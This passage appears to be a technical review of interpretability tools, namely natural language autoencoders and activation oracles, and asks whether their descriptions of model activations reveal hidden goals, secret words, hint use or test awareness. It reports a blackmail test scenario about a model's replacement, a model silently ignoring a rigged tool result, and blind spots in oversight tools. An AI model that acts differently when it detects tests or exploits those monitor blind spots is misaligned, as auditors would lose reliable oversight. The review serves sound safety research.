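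One result suggests that the vectors contributed to the explanations. Explanations from autoencoders for a later layer of the same model mentioned specific preferences but not reward models, and earlier research also found no reward-model features at later layers. If the verbalizer had relied only on its weights, the choice of layer should have mattered less.

The method may also help with the secret-word models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes in words the difference between a secret-keeping model's vectors and the original model's. Taking the difference largely cancels out what the two models share. For most of the models studied, the description revealed the secret word. On the harder task of detecting that training had made a model misbehave, the method beat a test based only on the model's answers but not the best existing methods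 for comparing models.

### Signs that a model recognises a test

Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would in ordinary use. The written reasoning of some recent models includes statements that a scenario looks like a test, and researchers want to know whether a model can represent this internally without writing it.

One of Anthropic's tests checks whether Claude will blackmail an engineer after learning that the engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 didn't, and it never mentioned a test in its written reasoning. But a description of one of its activation vectors read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

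To measure how common this is, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from each response and had another model check their descriptions for references to being tested. A response counted as aware if at least one description contained such a reference. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6's responses counted as aware on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. The figure was 16% on a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, although the model never stated there that it was being tested. In ordinary use of Claude's website, the figure was less than 1%.

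The absolute numbers are hard to interpret because one mention in 50 descriptions is enough to count. If every description had an independent 0.6% chance of mentioning a test, the chance of at least one mention in 50 would be 1 − 0.994⁵⁰, or about 26%. So a very small share of the descriptions could produce the SWE-bench result. The gap between tests and ordinary use is stronger evidence, because the same rule applied to both. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly recommend using the measure only for comparisons. On the blackmail test, awareness of being tested showed up less often in this measure than in the model's written reasoning.

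In one further check, adding a vector associated with being tested increased the measured awareness, and subtracting the vector decreased it. In another, rewriting the test prompts to sound more natural generally lowered the measure or left it unchanged. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a casual request from someone who had just run the experiment.

The measure therefore tracks something that differs between tests and ordinary use, but that might not be a belief about being tested. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that records only that a prompt looks artificial, or is formatted like a benchmark, would respond to all of these changes in the same way.

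The researchers could also have asked the model afterwards whether it had been in a test. They prefer the verbalizer's descriptions because a follow-up question lets the model reconsider the whole conversation and notice clues it had missed. A model that deceives people might also lie in its answer. The verbalizer receives only one vector and is rewarded for conveying what it contains, so they think it might report accurately even when the target model would not. This argument is plausible but speculative, as the researchers acknowledge about part of it.

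### Invented details

The descriptions often contain confabulations, which are fluent but false claims. The description of the line break in the couplet quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which weren't in the prompt. These errors usually fit the text's theme. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text didn't mention.

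Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model split the descriptions into separate claims and compare each claim with the input text. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations. The researchers also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim worsened it more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. The differences were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

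The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, although more training should reduce it if true claims are more useful to the reconstructor. The quality of the writing declined. When Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, false claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

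A false detail may still help the reconstructor by pointing it in roughly the right direction. The name of a Korean chronicle, for example, signals that the text concerns Korean history, and may do so in fewer words than an accurate phrase. This would explain why the errors fit the theme, but it hasn't been established. The verbalizer might also be adding details that usually accompany such a theme, as language models often do.

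Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise people to read the descriptions for themes rather than rely on individual claims. They give more weight to a claim that recurs in the descriptions of several nearby tokens, because such claims were more likely to be true. This advice is sensible, but a verbalizer could make the same error at every token. Describing each vector takes about 500 tokens, so the researchers consider it impractical to describe every token in a conversation longer than about ten thousand tokens.

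The researchers also advise confirming any important finding by another method. In one case, they rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 used the tool but reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool and relied on that earlier result. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output. In the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool returned its answer and influenced the output more than the tool's result did.

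A reader can catch an invented quotation by checking the input, but can't tell from the input whether the model relied on an earlier calculation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured error rates only for claims about the text, not for claims about the model's reasoning.

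## Whether a reader of the translations can tell true accounts from false ones

Anthropic counts a description as good if a second model can rebuild the activation vector from it, but people who use the descriptions also need to know whether they are true. For example, an auditor should be able to tell a true account of a model ignoring a tool's result from a similar but false one.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that readers can tell true accounts from false ones, and then measures how well they can do so.

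### Swapping "king" and "queen"

Suppose a verbalizer V describes a vector h as "the king has left the castle", and a reconstructor R turns this sentence back into a vector close to h. Let σ be a rule that exchanges "king" and "queen" wherever they occur. We change the verbalizer so that it applies σ to everything it writes, and it now writes "the queen has left the castle". We also change the reconstructor so that it undoes the swap before it does anything else. The rebuilt vector is then

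R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

This is the same vector as before, so if the pair explained 70% of the variance, it still does. But a reader now thinks the vector is about a queen, and will choose a false account that mentions a queen over a true one that mentions a king.

Denamganaï proves this for every reversible rewriting of the descriptions and every score that depends only on the result of the round trip. A second proof shows that someone who takes the swapped descriptions literally does exactly as well as someone who reads the original descriptions but believes that "king" means queen and "queen" means king. What a reader learns therefore depends on whether the reader and the verbalizer use words the same way, and the score can't show whether they do. Unrestricted maps between networks and algorithms fail for a similar reason, since a perfect fit means little if the map can match anything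 to anything.

The proof rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that training produces swapped pairs. Denamganaï accepts that better reconstruction might still go with more useful descriptions among the autoencoders people actually train. The proof also doesn't account for the warm start and the penalty for changing style, which push the verbalizer towards ordinary English. We need experiments to find out how inaccurate the descriptions are in practice.

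### What the score rewards in practice

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) audited a publicly released autoencoder for the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The audit replaced one specific claim at a time with a false alternative and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. The original descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Replacing a claim made a difference of more than 0.05 for only about 2% of the 1,517 claims. Paraphrasing a description hardly affected the score, while masking its content words ruined it. The score therefore seems to depend on the general subject of the text and very little on particular facts.

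The 2% is a lower bound because the test often misses information that is in the vector. In a control where the vector was known to contain a topic, a similar test detected it only 28% of the time. Many of the specific facts may also be missing from the vector, in which case a verbalizer's claims about them have no basis in the vector.

Dingeto also trained small autoencoders on artificial stories, where every fact was known. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, false wording that the reconstruction relied on. A separately trained reconstructor couldn't use them. Changing the coded wording mattered in 53–89% of cases with the original reconstructor, but in only 8–23% with the separate one. So something like the king and queen swap can arise without anyone arranging it, at least in a toy setting.

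Dingeto's remedy is to train the model under study so that a simple linear predictor can recover chosen facts from its vectors. New verbalizers then got these facts right almost every time in the artificial stories, but only 44–46% of the time in a small pretrained language model. To use this remedy, someone must control the model's training and decide in advance which facts matter.

Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested the influence of the warm start, in which Claude guesses what a model might be thinking. They trained one autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B on normal guesses and another on guesses they had asked Claude to make false. For a passage about a Latin American textile workshop, for instance, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

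| | Normal guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 61% | 33% |
| Variance explained after reinforcement learning | 70% | 68% |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

A claim counted as plausible if another Claude model judged it true of the text. Reinforcement learning almost eliminated the difference in reconstruction between the two autoencoders, but the second still produced about a tenth as many plausible claims as the first. Reinforcement learning also made the first autoencoder's claims less accurate.

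One likely reason is that Claude nearly always quoted the last words of a passage correctly, even when told to lie. An autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about the last token explained 67% of the variance, so the other paragraphs may have contributed very little. Another possible reason is that the false claims varied with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor could learn to decode.

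The training removed material that was useless for reconstruction. When Zhang and Turner added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every guess, it disappeared within 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. Because the sentence was the same in every guess, it took up space without helping to identify the vector. Training can still leave in false sentences that vary with the text.

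These autoencoders were small, and their accounts were much less accurate than those from Anthropic's. In Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were plausible, 28% of claims about named things, and 24% of claims about details. It explained only 61% of the variance, less than the small autoencoders did, even though its accounts were more accurate. The comparison is loose because the models and training data were different.

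Denamganaï cites other audits that support the same conclusion. Chalnev, who invented the method independently, found that descriptions identified the right vector among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but took this mostly as evidence that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good. Anurin found that one model's reconstructor could use another model's descriptions fairly well, and concluded that much of the score comes from common-sense summaries of the preceding text. If so, a reader should be able to tell which text a description belongs to but have trouble judging the details.

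### Line-ups of one true account and its rivals

Denamganaï tested this on chatbot conversations, 96 for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B, using a released autoencoder for each model. A language model wrote a short true account of one aspect of each conversation, such as its topic or what the user asked for. It then wrote up to eight rival accounts by changing one or two claims, for example "trademark" to "copyright". Denamganaï kept a rival only if its new words were absent from the conversation and a judge who had read the conversation preferred the true account regardless of which was shown first.

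The reader of a line-up sees the accounts and one kind of evidence: the transcript, an activation vector from near the end of the conversation, or the autoencoder's description of that vector. The reader's score is the share of rivals it ranks below the true account, so guessing gives 0.5.

Some line-ups give away the answer without any evidence, for instance if the rivals all share an odd edit. Denamganaï therefore repeated each test with evidence from a different conversation. The result is a floor, and the gain is the share of the distance from the floor to a perfect score that the right evidence covers:

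gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

A language-model judge that read Qwen's descriptions scored 0.615, and its floor was 0.563. Its gain was therefore 0.052/0.437, or about 12%.

In an easier version of the task, the other accounts were true descriptions of other conversations. Readers that used Qwen's descriptions or vectors had gains of 58–74%, apart from one small model that did little better than guess. They could therefore usually tell which conversation an account came from. Against close rivals, these were the gains for Qwen:

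| Reader | Evidence | True account as first written | True account paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | Transcript | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Language-model judge | Description | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| The autoencoder's own reconstructor | Description | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Linear probe | Activation vector | 17.3% | 4.9% |

The reconstructor acts as a reader here by turning the description and each account into vectors and choosing the account whose vector is closest to the description's. Its gain depended on the wording. When the true account was paraphrased so that it no longer used the words the false accounts had copied, the gain fell to 2.0%, which was indistinguishable from zero. The judge still showed a gain after the paraphrase, so the descriptions contain some information about the details. Gemma's descriptions contained more, with a gain of about 25%.

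Denamganaï attributes the result to what training rewards. The verbalizer learns to describe one vector well enough for its partner to rebuild it, but it isn't trained to rule out a similar but false account. This is plausible, but another possible explanation is that a single vector near the end of a conversation holds little information about whether the user said "trademark" or "copyright". In the table, the linear probe used the vector itself and did no better than the readers of the descriptions. A probe built for that one question might find more. Until someone tries one, we can't say how much information is lost in the translation and how much was already missing from the vector.

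The transcript's near-perfect result is also partly due to the test's design, because a judge that read the transcript helped choose the rivals. A third proof shows why the transcript should do best even without this help. If the conversation settles whether an account is true, a vector computed from the conversation can't contain more information about that than the conversation does, and a description of the vector can't contain more than the vector. These line-ups therefore can't reveal any advantage of looking inside a model, but they do test the descriptions on easy cases where we know the answers.

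Private codes that only an autoencoder's own reconstructor can read don't explain the failure. Gemma's reconstructor gained as much from Qwen's descriptions as Qwen's own did. With Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's reconstructor had an advantage of 12.2 percentage points over Qwen's, but only when the original wording was kept. Readers couldn't reliably separate the rival accounts with either autoencoder. Other translators didn't solve the problem either. The judge gained at most 7% from the top 30 words of the logit lens. It gained 19% from the answers of an activation oracle for Gemma, although the oracle received only the general request "Describe this text."

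### A hint that the descriptions leave out

A stricter test needs a fact about the model's processing that readers can't determine from the transcript. Denamganaï used multiple-choice questions that the model answered with a single letter. Without a hint, Qwen chose B on one question. When the prompt said that a professor favoured D, Qwen switched to D, so the hint had caused the answer. When the prompt said that the professor favoured B, Qwen stayed with B, so the hint had made no difference. In both transcripts, Qwen gives the letter the professor favoured. Readers could tell the two cases apart only from the run without a hint, which none of them saw.

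Each reader had to choose between two accounts of the model's answer, that the hint drove it or that it was the model's own. Someone who knows the subject can often guess the true account without the translation, because hints that changed the answer always pointed to wrong options, while the others often pointed to right ones. Denamganaï therefore also scored the readers on sets where every hint was wrong.

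No reader of the descriptions gained more than 8% on any set, for either model. None of the descriptions from just before the answer (465 for Qwen and 630 for Gemma) mentioned a hint. But a linear probe on the same vectors could partly tell the two cases apart. Given a random case of each kind, the probe ranked them correctly 72–73% of the time for Qwen and 76–87% for Gemma, depending on the set of questions. On the Qwen questions where knowing the subject couldn't help, the figure was 84%, but there were so few examples that it could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 96%.

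The comparison is somewhat unfair to the autoencoder, because the probe was trained on labelled examples of this question, while a description must cover everything in a few short paragraphs. Denamganaï also chose the position where the probe did best on Qwen, and descriptions from other positions might have mentioned the hint. Still, a user who doesn't already suspect the hint has no reason to train that probe.

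Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a related test on Qwen3-8B. They showed the model 30 questions with the right option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked, and had a judge decide from a description whether the mark had caused a wrong answer. The judge's performance improved early in the autoencoder's training, but neither longer training nor a better design raised it further. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activation vectors may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. Denamganaï's probe results suggest that the vectors contain some, though those results came from different models and hints.

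### Where the descriptions help

Bazzani and Mossing also found cases where a model answered questions about a text more accurately from descriptions of its own activation vectors than from the text itself. This was true for almost all of the 32 wordings they used to ask Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog's author, the era of a book or the native language of an essay's writer.

Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than either from the text alone, so the text already contained the clues. This doesn't conflict with Denamganaï's third proof, which limits how much information a description can contain but not how easy that information is to use. Descriptions may therefore help a weak reader even when a strong one doesn't need them, and for the most capable models there may be no stronger reader.

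Better reconstruction didn't reliably make the descriptions more useful. The autoencoders improved on every test during the first 100 of 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's era and at naming a plausible method for a maths problem that Qwen had solved without writing out its reasoning. The proof allows reconstruction and usefulness to diverge in this way, and here they did so in autoencoders with ordinary training.

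### Blind spots and confidence in activation oracles

Activation oracles learn from questions with known answers, so they don't depend on a reconstruction score. But two studies of models that hide a secret word show that the oracles' answers can still be unreliable evidence of what a vector contains.

It seems natural to train an oracle on vectors from the very model one suspects. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, tried this with copies of Qwen3-8B, each trained to give hints about one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. For models trained only on this game, with no instruction to refuse questions about the word, these were the results:

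| Model whose vectors the oracle trained on | Named the exact word | Named the word or something close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The oracle expected to be best at finding a hidden word was the worst at it. When one model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on a leaf model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the oracle trained on a moon model did the reverse. The failures therefore came from the oracles rather than the model they were reading.

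A linear probe on the oracle's late layers could still identify the word far more often than chance. Removing the oracle's training from layers 18 to 23 restored more of the word's probability than removing it from other layers, so the oracle seems to receive the information and then fail to report it. The oracle may learn to ignore a word that is present in every training vector because it never helps to distinguish one right answer from another. The differences were smaller for models trained to refuse questions about the word, and the study covers only one family of copies and five words.

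A similar problem could affect natural language autoencoders. If every vector from an altered model shares some component, the reconstructor can add that component even when the description omits it, so mentioning it doesn't improve the reconstruction. Anthropic's auditors did use descriptions from an altered model to find a motivation it had been trained to have, so this doesn't always happen.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five ways of measuring an oracle's confidence in its answers. It tested them on four oracles, with 6,000 samples for each combination of method and oracle. The simplest method was to ask the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. One oracle wrote "100" nearly every time, and another gave its wrong answers higher ratings, on average, than its right ones. The ratings were no better than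 chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher rating 40–53% of the time, counting ties as half.

Asking the same question twenty times and counting how often the most common answer came back worked much better, at 72–89% with the standard amount of randomness. The best method was to give the oracle the 20 possible words and calculate how probable it found each one. This raised the figure to 92–96%, and it also made the answers more accurate:

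| Oracle | Right when answering freely | Right when choosing from 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% |

Most wrong answers in the free version were words like "secret" or "password", which took probability away from the real word. The oracles therefore had more information than their answers showed. But an auditor looking for an unknown motive has no list of 20 candidates, so they have to rely on repeated questions or on the probability the oracle assigns to its own answer.

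### Rebuilding the text before answering

When an oracle gives a wrong answer, nobody can tell whether it misread the vector or read it correctly and then answered badly. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) separates reading from answering with a method called AVPO. One model first tries to rebuild the original text from the activation vector of its last token. A second model then answers questions from the rebuilt text alone. A person can check the rebuilt text against the original.

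The first model starts by learning to copy texts of up to 64 tokens. It then writes eight attempts for each vector, and training makes the better ones more likely. An attempt scores highly if it supports correct answers about the gist and a detail of the text, and if its names and numbers match the original. Checking for matches penalises invented names directly, which a reconstruction score never does.

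The following results are for vectors from Llama-3.1-8B, on 1,560 new texts:

| Method | Gist | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 38.0% | 46.5% |
| UAV, the best earlier method | 45.4% | 53.1% |
| AVPO after copying only | 41.5% | 50.0% |
| AVPO after learning from its attempts | 59.3% | 62.4% |
| The same, with a smaller model doing the rebuilding | 62.5% | 62.3% |

AVPO improved on UAV by up to 17.1 points for gist and up to 9.3 for detail. On clinical summaries, which it wasn't trained on, it also produced made-up patient names far less often than the methods that answer directly.

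Some of the gain may come from learning to produce text the judge scores highly, since the same model scored both the training attempts and the main test. The rebuilt texts also became repetitive. In the last row, repeated four-token sequences made up at least half of the text in 37% of cases, compared with under 2% before the model learned from its attempts. The main comparison didn't include a natural language autoencoder, so it doesn't show which approach is more truthful.

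The bigger limitation is the choice of the source text as the target. Every claim in a reconstruction can be checked against that text, but an auditor usually has it already. Even a perfect copy of the input wouldn't reveal whether a model relied on a hint or recognised a test.

Bazzani and Mossing rewarded an autoencoder more directly for true claims. For the last 50 rounds of training, a judge compared the autoencoder's claims with the text, rewarding those it could verify and penalising those it could show to be false. The claims became substantially more accurate, and the only clear drawback was that the descriptions mentioned artificially inserted concepts less often. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague, presumably because a vague claim is hard to prove false. However, the judge can check only claims about the text, so it can't directly correct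 a false account of the model's reasoning.

### Descriptions as hypotheses

Defenders of natural language autoencoders can reply that much of this criticism addresses a use nobody recommends. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tell people to read for themes and confirm anything important by another method. A source of hypotheses can be valuable even if most of them are wrong, as long as they are easy to check. Their descriptions did lead them to the faulty translated training data, and Anthropic has continued to use the method. According to Bazzani and Mossing, it turned up cases during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 in which the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned.

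Šekrst and Geld accept that the origin of a hypothesis doesn't matter as long as somebody can test it, but they object that this advice works best where people need it least. Researchers can check a claim about ordinary behaviour by changing the model's internal state or searching its training data. For a claim about a hidden objective or a belief about being tested, they know the right answer only in models where they planted the objective themselves. Confirming such a claim about any other model requires an independent test.

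This strong objection somewhat overstates the lack of tests. Denamganaï's hint experiment concerned a fact about the model's processing, and running the model again without the hint settled it. An investigator who suspects a particular cause can often test it in the same way, by removing it. Investigators have no such comparison for claims about what a model intends or believes, which are the claims people most want the descriptions to support.

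The hint experiment also raises a problem that the reply doesn't address. Over a thousand descriptions never mentioned the hint, and checking descriptions can remove false hypotheses but can't supply missing ones. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator might treat the absence of a suspicious description as evidence that a model is innocent, and the results so far don't support that inference.
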